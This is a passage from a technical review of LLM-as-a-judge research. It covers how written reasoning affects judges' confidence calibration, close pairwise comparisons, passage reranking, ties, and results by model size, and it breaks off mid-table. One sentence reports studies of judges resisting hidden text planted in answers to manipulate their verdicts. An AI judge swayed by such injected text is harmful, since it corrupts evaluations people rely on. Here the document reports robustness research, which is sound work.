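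The lost spread can contain useful information. If a judge gives one answer a 90% chance of a 7 and a 10% chance of an 8, and another answer 60% and 40%, the most likely score is 7 for both, but the second answer has the higher average, 7.4 compared with 7.1. Wang and colleagues compared answers by these averages and found that judges were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. When Llama-3.1-8B scored one answer at a time, its accuracy on RewardBench was 79.3% without reasoning and 72.7% with it. But the smaller judges did better with reasoning when they had to choose between two answers directly, so the benefit of reasoning can outweigh the lost spread.

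Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested the cause more directly in *The Cost of Reasoning*, using questions about images. They masked every mention of the final answer in a Qwen3-VL model's reasoning, then recalculated the probability of that answer. The prediction rejection ratio measures how well this probability separates right answers from wrong ones, and is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. The ratio was 0.498 without reasoning and 0.141 with it. Masking the answer raised it to 0.475, while masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210.

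After reasoning, the probability mostly reflects whether the answer matches what the model has already written. Welch and colleagues also found that longer reasoning was associated with lower confidence, so length doesn't explain the inflated confidence. The masking result was less clear on mathematics, where masking random tokens also did damage.

### Ways to recover a useful confidence

The simplest remedy that Chegini and colleagues tested was to average the probabilities from the fast and reasoned verdicts. These are the results for the untrained models on safety:

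| Model | Accuracy: fast | Accuracy: reasoned | Accuracy: average of both | Recall at 1%: fast | Recall at 1%: reasoned | Recall at 1%: average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 54.5% | 65.8% | 67.2% | 21.7% | 3.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 80.0% | 77.7% | 79.0% | 31.8% | 29.5% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.6% | 78.9% | 79.2% | 33.5% | 21.7% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.4% | 81.9% | 81.8% | 32.6% | 30.4% | 33.9% |
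| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.5% | 81.8% | 82.2% | 36.1% | 24.1% | 33.0% |

Averaging kept nearly all of the accuracy and recovered most or all of the lost recall, probably because the fast probability breaks ties. If reasoning gives two texts a score of almost 1, and their fast scores were 0.95 and 0.30, the averages are about 0.98 and 0.65. Averaging adds little time, since a fast verdict takes a fraction as long as a reasoned one. Chegini and colleagues don't report results of averaging for the trained classifier, which had lost the most recall.

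Telling judges to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least 90% certain helped QwQ when it reasoned. Its recall on ToxicChat rose from 21.5% to 40.1% at a 1% false positive rate, but verdicts without reasoning still did better.

For QwQ's fast verdicts, token probabilities are clearly a better choice than the confidence the judge states on a scale from 0 to 100. At a 1% false positive rate, recall was 30.6% with token probabilities and 10.0% with stated confidence. On several tests stated confidence had zero recall, probably because the judge uses only a few round numbers, so many texts get the same score. Reasoning removed most of the advantage of token probabilities, with recall at 16.8% against 15.5% for stated confidence.

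A linear probe is a simple formula that estimates the chance that a verdict is right from the judge's internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text), without using the judge's stated confidence or token probabilities. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on activations from the last token of reasoned verdicts, using about 23,000 labelled comparisons for training and testing. The probe needs one run of the judge, whereas measuring agreement among sampled verdicts took ten.

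The probes were assessed by expected calibration error (ECE), where lower is better. To calculate ECE, verdicts are grouped into bands by confidence, and the gaps between average confidence and accuracy in each band are averaged, weighted by the number of verdicts. The table shows results for two of the judges on benchmarks that were not used to train the probes.

| Judge and benchmark | Stated confidence | Agreement among ten verdicts | Probe |
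|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.243 | 0.077 |
| Qwen 32B, JudgeBench | 0.107 | 0.276 | 0.059 |
| Llama 70B, RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.052 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B, RewardBench | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

The probes did best on the hard benchmark and worst on the easy one, where their confidence estimates were too low. Expected calibration error (ECE) can make an overconfident judge look better than it is on easy items. A judge that is 95% confident in every judgment and right 93% of the time has an ECE of only 0.02, even though its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong.

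The probes were a much smaller improvement for spotting bad verdicts. Their AUROC on JudgeBench ranged from 0.52 to 0.71 across seven judges. They scored higher than stated confidence for six of the seven, but usually by less than 0.02. Token probabilities scored between 0.44 and 0.64, and were close to chance for five of the seven judges. But these probabilities seem to cover more of the response than the verdict, so they aren't a clean test of confidence in the verdict.

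A later system uses a readout trained for decisions in general. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested their company's model, which turns its internal state into a probability without writing any reasoning. Its ECE was 0.074 when marking mathematics solutions, against 0.141 for token probabilities from the same underlying model. But on problems that the student model mostly failed, it gave solutions an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, when only 17% were. Like Radharapu and colleagues' probes, it needs to be checked on the mix of items it will judge.

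### Evidence that reasoning improves calibration

Reasoning made confidence less useful in *Reasoning's Razor*, but Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) seem to show the opposite in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They asked six reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts factual and reasoning questions, and had each model place its confidence in one of ten bands. They evaluated the confidence ratings using ECE, AUROC and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The reasoning model did better on all three measures in 33 of 36 comparisons.

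The researchers tested Qwen3-32B with thinking both on and off, but its published results with thinking on are identical to those of QwQ, a different model, on all six question sets. One set of figures is probably a copying error, so the comparison may be unreliable. A better test used a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. When Yoon and colleagues cut out its reasoning on trivia questions, ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.150 and AUROC fell from 0.782 to 0.689. Forcing the models to reason for longer than usual did not reliably improve calibration further.

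Much of the conflict comes from how researchers measured confidence. Yoon and colleagues used stated confidence, while Chegini and colleagues mainly used token probabilities. When Chegini and colleagues tried stated confidence, reasoning improved their results too, raising QwQ's recall from 10.0% to 15.5%. The metrics also differ. ECE and the Brier score average over all answers, while recall at a 1% false positive rate depends on the few most confident errors.

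Welch and colleagues compared several ways of measuring confidence on the same model and questions. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio for Qwen3-VL-8B without and with reasoning. In the self-check, the model receives its own answer and gives a probability that the answer is correct.

| Image questions | Token probability | Self-check | Agreement among ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.71 → 0.31 | 0.53 → 0.26 |
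| General knowledge | 0.53 → 0.24 | 0.47 → 0.44 | 0.44 → 0.48 |
| Expert-level subjects | 0.45 → 0.12 | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.11 → 0.43 |
| Mathematics | 0.43 → 0.22 | 0.47 → 0.56 | 0.35 → 0.68 |

Reasoning made token probabilities less informative on all four sets, but it made agreement among sampled answers more informative on three. This fits the formula above, because sampling several lines of reasoning reveals uncertainty that a single line doesn't show. But the sampled answers have to vary enough. In Radharapu and colleagues' tests, confidence measured by agreement was too high for Llama judges and too low for Qwen judges.

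More recent results are mixed, even within a single way of measuring. *TRAPSBench* (2026) tested whether models decline to answer unanswerable questions about videos. Thinking made Gemini 2.5 Flash decline 4 to 13 points more often but made Qwen3-VL worse, and a smaller reasoning budget barely changed the calibration of Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), however, Gemini 2.5 Flash became more overconfident as it reasoned more. It had to estimate how confident experts were in statements about climate science, which is a different skill from knowing when its own answer is wrong, and its excess confidence grew from 6% to 21.3% as its budget rose from 0 to 384 tokens.

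*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examined 15,282 pieces of reasoning from 15 models. Training models to reason made them express uncertainty more often, but these expressions often didn't predict whether the answer was right. Well-calibrated confidence was one of the best predictors.

The latest version of the favourable view is that reasoning models need separate training for their confidence before and after they reason. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models to give a confidence score at each point. They trained the first score to match the share of several attempts at the question that succeeded, and the second to match whether the particular attempt succeeded. On one set of mathematics problems, this cut a 7B model's ECE by 52.5% compared with the best method that used only one confidence score.

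A model's confidence before it attempts a problem should differ from its confidence afterwards, because an attempt can reveal whether it has found a good solution. Some polarization is therefore healthy. If the model is perfectly calibrated, its initial confidence equals its average final confidence over all the attempts it might make. A model that expects to solve a problem 70% of the time may finish one attempt with a confidence of 0.99 and another with 0.2, but if its final confidence averages 0.95, it is overconfident. The same test would work for a judge that estimates, before reasoning, how likely its reasoned verdict is to be right. The probability it assigns to its fast verdict can't serve as that estimate, because reasoning may change the verdict.

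## Close comparisons and graded scores

A judge whose probabilities have moved towards 0 and 1 has little room to express that one answer is only slightly better than another. Reasoning very probably changes more verdicts on pairs of answers that are close in quality, but this doesn't mean it lowers accuracy more on those pairs.

### Changed verdicts and lost accuracy

A simple model shows the difference. It is an illustration and isn't fitted to any data. Suppose one answer is better than the other by an amount d, and the judge perceives this gap with a random error whose standard deviation is s. The judge chooses correctly whenever the gap it perceives is above zero, so

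accuracy = Φ(d/s)

where Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. Let s be 1 for fast verdicts, and suppose that reasoning makes the judge noisier and raises s to 1.5. If the errors in the two modes are independent, the model gives these results, with changed verdicts as shares of all verdicts and losses calculated before rounding:

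| Quality gap (d) | Fast accuracy | Reasoned accuracy | Changed from right to wrong | Changed from wrong to right | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 57.9% | 55.3% | 25.9% | 23.3% | 2.6 points |
| 1 | 84.1% | 74.8% | 21.2% | 11.9% | 9.4 points |
| 3 | 99.9% | 97.7% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 2.1 points |

At the smallest gap, reasoning changes almost half of the verdicts, but it corrects almost as many as it spoils because the fast judge was barely better than chance. At the largest gap, the extra noise rarely affects the verdict. The loss in accuracy peaks at 9.7 points when d is about 1.2, where the fast judge is right 89% of the time. Counting changed verdicts is therefore a poor way to locate the harm, since most of it occurs outside the near-ties.

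If reasoning instead lowered s from 1.5 to 1, every loss in the table would become a gain of the same size. Reasoning therefore has the largest effect at moderate gaps, whether it helps or hurts.

A systematic bias would instead reduce accuracy most on the closest pairs, because its errors don't cancel. If reasoning leaves s at 1 but shifts the perceived gap by 0.5 against the better answer, accuracy becomes Φ(d − 0.5). It falls by 19.7 points at d = 0.2, 15.0 at d = 1 and 0.5 at d = 3. At d = 0.2, the judge gets only 38% of pairs right.

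The loss in accuracy depends on how often the bias favours the worse answer. If reasoning makes the judge favour long answers, and the better answer is the longer one in half of the pairs, the bias helps on those pairs and hurts on the rest. In that case, the losses shrink to 0.9, 2.9 and 0.2 points. A bias therefore seriously reduces accuracy on close comparisons only when it usually favours the worse answer, as a preference for elaborate answers does on RM-Bench's Hard tier.

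The cost of a wrong verdict also depends on its use. Developers often combine many comparisons into a ranking, and Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that contradictory verdicts on close pairs barely affect the result. They use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a strength θ and sets the probability that item i beats item j at

1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

When two items differ in strength by 0.1, the stronger one should win 52.5% of the time, so a verdict for either is unsurprising. When they differ by 3, the stronger one should win 95.3% of the time, so a verdict for the weaker one is strong evidence of a mistake.

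To test the argument, they had six models compare 200 school texts for readability and 200 student essays for quality, showing each pair in both orders. They then checked whether the more consistent judges produced rankings closer to the human ones. Across the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, consistency on the closest quarter of pairs hardly predicted ranking quality (a rank correlation of 0.25), while consistency on the most distant quarter predicted it well (0.90). On the school texts, GPT-5.4 nano ranked less accurately than GPT-5.4 mini, although it was more consistent on close pairs (72% against 66%). It was less consistent on distant ones (90% against 96%).

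Brocai and Becker didn't compare fast verdicts with reasoned ones, but their result suggests that some changed verdicts do less harm than others. This is less reassuring for a developer choosing among several answers from one model, or ranking models of nearly equal ability, because almost all the pairs being compared are close.

### Measurements by quality gap

No published study appears to report the accuracy of the same judge's fast and reasoned verdicts at each size of quality gap, or at each level of disagreement among human raters.

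The nearest study is *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, which measures consistency. Its 13 judges compared six answers to each of 650 questions. The answers in the wide-gap set came from six models of very different ability, while those in the close set all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judges saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie. A pair counted as inconsistent if the two verdicts didn't match. The figures below are averages calculated from the individual judges' results.

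| | Wide gaps | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent pairs, with an explanation before the verdict | 14.7% | 41.3% |
| Inconsistent pairs, with the verdict alone | 16.6% | 43.6% |
| Judges that were more consistent with an explanation | 10 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Average size of the change, in either direction | 2.8 points | 6.3 points |

Explaining the verdict first made the judges about two points more consistent on average in both sets, so reasoning was no more harmful overall on close pairs. But its effects on individual judges were larger there. It lowered Qwen3-30B's inconsistency from 64.9% to 41.3% and raised DeepSeek-V3's from 34.9% to 46.7%.

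These figures can't settle the question of accuracy. A judge that called every pair a tie would be perfectly consistent, and models such as DeepSeek-R1 normally reason before answering even when the prompt asks only for a verdict. People are inconsistent on close pairs too. When different people judged the same pair in opposite orders, their verdicts conflicted on 33.2% of close pairs and 14.5% of wide-gap pairs.

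The judges seem to be inconsistent partly because their criteria shift from one comparison to the next. When a judge wrote one set of criteria for each question and applied it to every pair of answers, its inconsistency fell by about a sixth.

The judge's uncertainty is a rougher measure of how close two responses are in quality. In Wu and colleagues' RM-Bench results, reasoning changed far more verdicts when the judge was unsure, and most of those changes corrected mistakes.

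However, a judge can also be unsure about a pair with a wide gap. For example, one answer to a mathematics problem may be right and the other wrong, with no obvious sign of which is which. In *Scientific Discovery under Validation Congestion via Multi-Fidelity Pairwise Rankings* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5, set to high reasoning effort, judged which of two compounds had the higher value of a measured property. Its accuracy was near chance when the values were similar and only 65–66% when they were furthest apart. In terms of the model above, s was large, so even a wide gap was hard to detect. The experiment did not include fast verdicts for comparison.

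### Scoring one item at a time

The best-controlled evidence that reasoning can make a model worse at fine distinctions comes from studies of search engines. A search engine typically fetches a hundred or so passages with a quick method, then a second model, called a reranker, puts them in a better order. A pointwise reranker scores each passage separately, much as an AI judge might score two answers separately and prefer the one with the higher score.

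Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes as rerankers, with two versions of each. Both versions learned from the same set of about 386,000 examples, each with a query, a passage and a label for whether the passage was relevant. The standard version learned to give the label immediately. The reasoning version learned from reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 to write its own before giving the label. Both versions score a passage by the probability of "true" when the only alternative is "false".

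They also ran the reasoning version with its reasoning switched off, by filling in a sentence saying that it had finished thinking. The tests used five sets of queries from MS MARCO, the web search collection that supplied the training examples, and the 12 sets in BRIGHT, where finding the right passage takes some reasoning. The table gives NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the most relevant passages are ranked nearer the top of the first ten.

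| Test and model size | Standard | Reasoning | Reasoning switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO, 1.5B | 61.3 | 55.9 | 56.7 |
| MS MARCO, 3B | 61.5 | 57.8 | 58.3 |
| MS MARCO, 7B | 62.4 | 57.4 | 58.8 |
| BRIGHT, 1.5B | 19.0 | 15.6 | 11.6 |
| BRIGHT, 3B | 24.6 | 23.6 | 23.4 |
| BRIGHT, 7B | 31.0 | 27.8 | 30.8 |

The reasoning version scored lower than the standard one at all three model sizes. From the smallest model to the largest, the gaps were 5.3, 3.7 and 5.0 points on MS MARCO and 3.4, 1.0 and 3.2 points on BRIGHT. Switching the reasoning off in the 7B model raised its score by 1.4 points on MS MARCO and 3.0 on BRIGHT, which is more striking because the model had been trained only to answer after reasoning.

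The reason may be that the reasoning version scores partly relevant passages as high as the best ones. On one of the MS MARCO sets, both 7B versions scored roughly 70% of passages below 0.1. The standard version gave 11.4% a middling score (between 0.1 and 0.9) and 19.7% a score above 0.9. The reasoning version gave almost none a middling score and 29.0% a score above 0.9. With its reasoning switched off, the same model gave 21.4% a middling score.

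In one case, the query was about how to help a jammed finger, and the passage mainly explained how a jammed finger differs from a broken one, mentioning a splint in passing. In its reasoning, the judge described the passage as "somewhat relevant", then chose "true" because it had only two options. The resulting score was 0.999, compared with 0.374 from the standard version.

With reasoning switched on, the 7B reasoning version made better yes-or-no decisions about passages than with it switched off on four of the five MS MARCO sets, but it ranked the passages worse on average. The decisions used a cut-off of 0.5 and were scored by F1, which balances missed passages against false alarms. The standard version also classified passages better than the reasoning version, so the loss of gradation in the reasoning version's scores can't explain all of the standard version's lead in ranking.

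Averaging the scores from eight separate lines of reasoning brought back some intermediate scores, as one would expect if a single line hides the judge's uncertainty. It raised the 7B model from 57.4 to 59.2 on MS MARCO and from 27.8 to 30.7 on BRIGHT. Even with averaging, the model scored no higher than the standard version, which needs only one short run.

Reasoning helped in some cases. The reasoning version beat the standard one on four of BRIGHT's 12 sets at 1.5B, six at 3B and one at 7B, and it won on competition mathematics at every size. Switching reasoning off in the smallest model also lowered its BRIGHT score by four points. But on average, the two smaller rerankers ordered BRIGHT's passages worse than the initial search, which scored 27.0 using queries expanded with GPT-4's help. The smaller rerankers' results may therefore be weak evidence of how a competent judge would perform.

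In *Beyond Polarization*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with models of up to 32 billion parameters. After training, direct scoring beat reasoning in nearly every test. Qwen3-32B scored 73.7 without reasoning and 70.1 with it on one MS MARCO set, and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Results without special training were more mixed. On BRIGHT, an untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 15.3 with reasoning and 11.1 without.

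They then tried three repairs on Qwen3 models:

- Reinforcement learning rewarded the reasoning model for correct labels. It matched or beat direct scoring at classification in eight of nine tests, but still trailed by 0.3 to 3.7 points in ranking.
- Labels from 0 to 4 taught the model about partial relevance. They improved the reasoning version, and at 14B it edged past ordinary direct scoring on one set (70.7 against 69.9). But they improved direct scoring as well, to 73.3.
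- A separate scorer read the query, the passage and the finished reasoning. It trailed direct scoring by 0.4 to 7.9 points.

Chen and colleagues suggest that written reasoning is too coarse for ranking. A yes-or-no decision depends only on which side of a threshold a passage falls, but ranking depends on small differences that words tend to lose. To test this, they trained a model to give its label both before and after its reasoning. On one MS MARCO set, ranking by the first label scored 72.7 and ranking by the last scored 68.2, although the two labels were the same.

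This test is not decisive. The second label comes after both the first label and the reasoning, so the model could copy the first label, which would also produce extreme probabilities. The scorer can also still see the query and the passage, so it need not rely on the reasoning alone. The loss may come from how the model was trained, and Chen and colleagues accept that other methods might remove it.

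Among judges of answers, the finding applies most directly to those that score each answer separately. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge using a 20-level scale gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. It could often tell these tied answers apart when asked to compare them directly. On the 3,662 tied pairs where the reference measure preferred one answer, it chose correctly 78.5% of the time, ranging from 66.3% on the smallest gaps to 94.1% on the largest.

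Direct comparison may therefore avoid much of the damage, and reasoning did help the small judges in Wang and colleagues' experiments when they made direct comparisons. *Re³Rank* (2026), a reranker, uses reasoning to order a whole list of passages together. Its results suggest that reasoning helps most when the relevant evidence is spread over several passages.

### Ties and questions with no answer

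Sometimes the right verdict is a tie. An experiment on ordinary questions gives some reason to think that reasoning could make a judge less likely to reach that verdict.

Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, gave seven models 31 questions designed to have no determinate answer. Most asked for forecasts of one-off events, and others concerned invented things or strategic dilemmas. The options for each included "cannot be determined", which counted as correct. Another 14 control questions, in arithmetic or probability, had definite answers. The prompts asked for five different amounts of reasoning, and each model answered every version five times, for 7,875 responses in all.

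| Instruction | Recognized that there was no answer |
|---|---|
| Answer directly | 77.1% |
| Reason in three steps or fewer | 66.5% |
| Reason in about seven steps | 64.7% |
| Reason in about fifteen steps | 64.4% |
| Reason with no limit | 62.1% |

Recognition fell by 15 points between the first instruction and the last, and more than two thirds of that drop came with the first few steps. On the control questions, accuracy was 83.7% with direct answers and only 1.7 points lower on average with reasoning. The last row may not represent the longest reasoning, because in a pilot run Mistral 7B wrote about seven steps with no limit and about fifteen when asked for fifteen.

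The effect also varied between questions in the pilot. Mistral identified a question about a future AI treaty as unanswerable in two of three direct replies, one of three after brief reasoning, and none after longer reasoning. It identified a question about an invented term as unanswerable only after longer reasoning. In the main experiment, the drop was clear in three of the seven models, and one of the others improved. An additional analysis that allowed the effect of reasoning to vary by question still suggested harm, but the result fell just short of the certainty threshold Bogdan had set in advance.

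The drop is also hard to interpret because "Cannot be determined" was the right choice on all 31 questions, so anything that made a model more willing to commit to an answer would look like an error. To show that reasoning makes models worse at recognizing unanswerable questions, the experiment would also need similar-looking questions that do have an answer, and dice problems and multiplication are not very similar to geopolitical forecasts. Some of the forecasts arguably deserve a best guess.

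The experiment tests answering rather than judging, but it suggests a risk for judges that can declare a tie. A judge that compares two equally good answers in writing will probably find some difference between them, and may then pick a winner because of it.

Declaring fewer ties can sometimes be an improvement. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) distinguishes ties between equivalent answers, where the judge has ignored differences in presentation, from ties between answers with a moderate quality gap, where the judge has missed a real difference. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), judges comparing search passages tended to declare ties even when one passage was good and the other bad. When they did pick a winner, they were right more than 85% of the time. Reasoning that led such judges to declare fewer ties could well improve them.

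When two answers are equally good, picking a winner at random does little damage to a ranking because the errors cancel over many comparisons. Reasoning does more damage when it leads the judge to keep picking winners for the same kind of superficial reason, such as extra length or a list of citations, because one style of answer then wins comparisons that should be ties. Researchers could test for this by running a judge with and without reasoning on pairs with no quality gap, a moderate gap and a wide gap, and recording how often it declares a tie in each group. Reasoning would be harmful rather than helpful if it removed ties mainly from the equal pairs.

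## Model family, size and training

The effect of reasoning also depends on the model, because a pair of answers that is easy for one judge can be so hard for another that its choice is close to random. Laddha and colleagues ran 13 judges both with and without reasoning on the same 64,824 answers, and the effect of reasoning ranged from a gain of 22 points to a loss of 3.

### Small judges with a reference answer

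The table gives their overall results, with gains in the sign used here. The last column is a calculation explained below.

| Judge | Fast accuracy | Reasoned accuracy | Reasoning gain (points) | Gain if c = 40% and h = 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 43.15% | 65.53% | +22.38 | +20.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 79.76% | 81.77% | +2.01 | +3.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 86.79% | 83.70% | −3.09 | +0.1 |
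| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 73.92% | 79.91% | +5.99 | +6.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 77.65% | 76.89% | −0.76 | +4.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 77.45% | 86.62% | +9.17 | +4.4 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 67.92% | 76.37% | +8.45 | +8.8 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 84.11% | 85.96% | +1.85 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 87.56% | 87.81% | +0.25 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 88.96% | 87.43% | −1.53 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 89.51% | 87.93% | −1.58 | −1.2 |
| Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | 88.22% | 87.61% | −0.61 | −0.6 |
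| Phi-4, 14B | 89.55% | 87.17% | −2.38 | −1.2 |

In the Qwen3 family, the gain from reasoning falls steadily with model size and turns negative between 4B and 8B. From 4B upwards, it falls because fast accuracy keeps rising while reasoned accuracy stays between 87.4% and 87.9%, so the decline doesn't show that larger models overthink more.

The arithmetic from the first section can reproduce this pattern even if all the models reason equally reliably. If every judge corrects 40% of its wrong fast verdicts and spoils 6% of its right ones, the arithmetic gives all five of the Qwen3 models' gains to within about 0.6 points. These rates were chosen to fit those models. The fit shows that better fast verdicts are enough to turn a gain into a loss, but it doesn't prove that the rates were constant, because Laddha and colleagues don't report the paired verdicts.

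The same two rates also predict the gain to within 2.3 points for five of the eight judges from other families. The exceptions are Llama 3.1 8B and the two larger Qwen2.5 models. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B have almost the same fast accuracy, but their gains differ by ten points because the 7B model is much more accurate when it reasons. Fast accuracy therefore predicts most, but not all, of the differences between judges.

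Qwen2.5-7B's fast verdicts were 95.9% accurate on mathematics and 58.7% accurate on general reasoning. Laddha and colleagues suspect that its training concentrated on mathematics, although they didn't test this. Phi-4 and the Qwen3 models they tested had a gap of only about ten points between the two subjects. Reasoning may therefore seem to help some families more than others because their fast verdicts differ in accuracy when the format is unfamiliar.

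Llama 3.2 1B had the largest gain in the table and started from very low accuracy. Without reasoning, it was right on 43% of items, while calling every answer correct would have scored at least 60% on each problem set. About 6% of its verdicts without reasoning were unreadable, but even the readable ones were right only 46% of the time.

Extra training in reasoning had mixed effects. Phi-4-Reasoning and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus scored 88.24% and 88.75%, slightly better than Phi-4 when it reasoned but worse than Phi-4's fast verdicts. At 3.8B parameters, the reasoning-trained version scored 83.32%, 4.3 points below Phi-4-mini's reasoned verdicts.

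### Small judges without a reference answer

Jayarao and colleagues tested three of the same Qwen3 models on RewardBench, where the judge compares two answers without a reference. The table shows averages across their four categories. The last two columns give the gain from reasoning as a share of the fast judge's errors, for this study and for Laddha and colleagues'.

| Qwen3 model | Fast accuracy | Reasoned accuracy | Reasoning gain (points) | Net share of errors removed | Same share with a reference answer |
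|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 51.95% | 62.02% | +10.07 | 21% | 26% |
| 1.7B | 67.61% | 77.94% | +10.34 | 32% | 12% |
| 4B | 79.11% | 89.66% | +10.55 | 51% | 2% |

Reasoning gains about ten points at every model size. Larger models have fewer errors to correct, so reasoning removes a larger share of their errors. With a reference answer, that share shrinks as the models get larger.

A likely reason is that a RewardBench verdict often has to be worked out, which a larger model does better. Reasoning raised the 0.6B model's accuracy by 19 points on both ordinary chat and the mathematics and code category. But on trickier chat and safety it still scored below 50%, worse than guessing. At 4B, reasoning added 18.7 points on trickier chat and 19.0 on mathematics and code. (The paired counts discussed earlier imply 14.9 points for mathematics and code, so the exact size of that gain is uncertain.)

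Jayarao and colleagues also gave the fast judges a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This raised the 4B model's accuracy on mathematics and code from 77.1% to 85.7%, nearly half the improvement that reasoning produced. The reference did not help the 0.6B model, whose accuracy fell from 51.5% to 50.1%. So a reference gives a capable judge some of the accuracy it would otherwise gain from reasoning, which leaves less to gain by adding reasoning.

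The wording of the prompt can matter more than reasoning. On safety, the 4B model's accuracy was 84.2% without reasoning. Adding a detailed marking guide raised it to 95.3%, still without reasoning, while reasoning without the guide raised it only to 87.7%. The guide defined a proper refusal and penalised refusals of harmless requests, so the judge no longer had to choose its own policy.

Results from Qwen3-8B show that the accuracy losses among larger models in the first table are not a general effect of size. When Qwen3-8B had a reference answer, reasoning lowered its accuracy by 1.5 points. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, which had no reference answer, reasoning raised the accuracy of the 1.7B, 4B and 8B models by 4.5 to 8.3 points.

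### Reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

*Reasoning Model Is Superior LLM-Judge, Yet Suffers from Biases* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared four larger reasoning models with ordinary models from the same base or series. Each cell gives the ordinary model's accuracy, then the reasoning model's. LLMBar tests whether a judge prefers the answer that follows the user's instruction, and BiasBench tests whether superficial qualities mislead it.

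| Pair | RewardBench | JudgeBench | LLMBar | BiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 89.7 → 91.2 | 84.2 → 80.5 | 76.5 → 79.0 | 81.3 → 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | 89.3 → 91.1 | 60.4 → 79.8 | 67.7 → 79.3 | 82.5 → 67.5 |
| Qwen3-30B, Instruct → Thinking | 89.9 → 92.0 | 74.0 → 83.9 | 59.3 → 83.1 | 81.3 → 77.5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, Instruct → Thinking | 89.0 → 92.9 | 79.5 → 82.4 | 64.6 → 77.6 | 80.0 → 75.0 |

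The reasoning model was more accurate in every pair on RewardBench and in three of the four on JudgeBench, with the clearest improvements in code and mathematics. The JudgeBench scores show the same pattern as those of small judges. The ordinary models' scores span 24 points, while the reasoning models' scores are all within about four points of each other. The gain shrinks as the ordinary model improves, and with the strongest one, DeepSeek-V3, the reasoning model (DeepSeek-R1) does worse. R1's loss comes from knowledge questions. Huang and colleagues attribute it to a training method that made R1 more likely to invent facts, but they don't test this explanation.

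Reasoning models were also better at applying the criterion they were given. Huang and colleagues selected pairs in which one answer was better overall but the other was better in a single respect, such as helpfulness. They first asked the judge which answer was better overall, then asked it to consider only that respect. Among the pairs where the judge had first chosen the better overall answer, DeepSeek-V3 correctly switched to the other answer on 87.8% and the reasoning model R1 on 95.2%. The reasoning model also did better in the other three model comparisons.

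Huang and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models are better at resisting attacks that hide text in an answer to manipulate the judge. On average, this was true of three model pairs, but QwQ was slightly easier to manipulate than Qwen2.5-32B.

Susceptibility to superficial qualities grew in all four pairs. Huang and colleagues think that reasoning models work through a list of criteria, which rewards answers for qualities such as length or concreteness. The scores are consistent with a test of only 80 items. If so, the two smaller losses would be three and four items. The losses of 13 items for R1 and 12 for QwQ are harder to attribute to chance.

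Jayarao and colleagues found the opposite for length in Qwen3-4B. When they had another model pad the worse answer, the judge's consistency was 73.9% without reasoning and 83.5% with it. Reasoning also made the judge more consistent when they swapped the answers' order or claimed that most people preferred one of them. Both results can be right, because BiasBench covers other superficial qualities and the models were trained differently.

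The bias on BiasBench also depends heavily on the prompt. When Huang and colleagues had judges follow an evaluation plan that separated primary from secondary criteria, R1's score rose from 65.0% to 97.5% and V3's from 81.3% to 98.8%. The bias is therefore avoidable even with long reasoning. However, the researchers wrote part of this version of the plan themselves for different types of problem, which may have suited it to the test.

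The models in each pair differ in training as well as in how much they reason before giving a verdict. The results help a developer choose between two models, but they can't show what would happen if one of the models stopped reasoning.

### Reasoning effort in OSWorld-Pro

Commercial models often let the user set a level of reasoning effort, so researchers can vary reasoning within one model. The most detailed test of this on AI judges is *OSWorld-Pro*, in which NVIDIA researchers ran three GPT-5.6 models at six effort levels. Sol is probably the largest of the three and Luna the smallest, based on their prices.

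The judge reads a recording, typically about 55 steps long, of an AI agent using a computer. For each step, it states which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step made progress towards it or completed it. The score is macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" so that the rarer verdict counts equally. The table shows four of the six levels.

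| Judge | Effort | Target | Feasible | Progress | Completed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | None | 94.5 | 67.5 | 69.5 | 67.8 | 74.8 |
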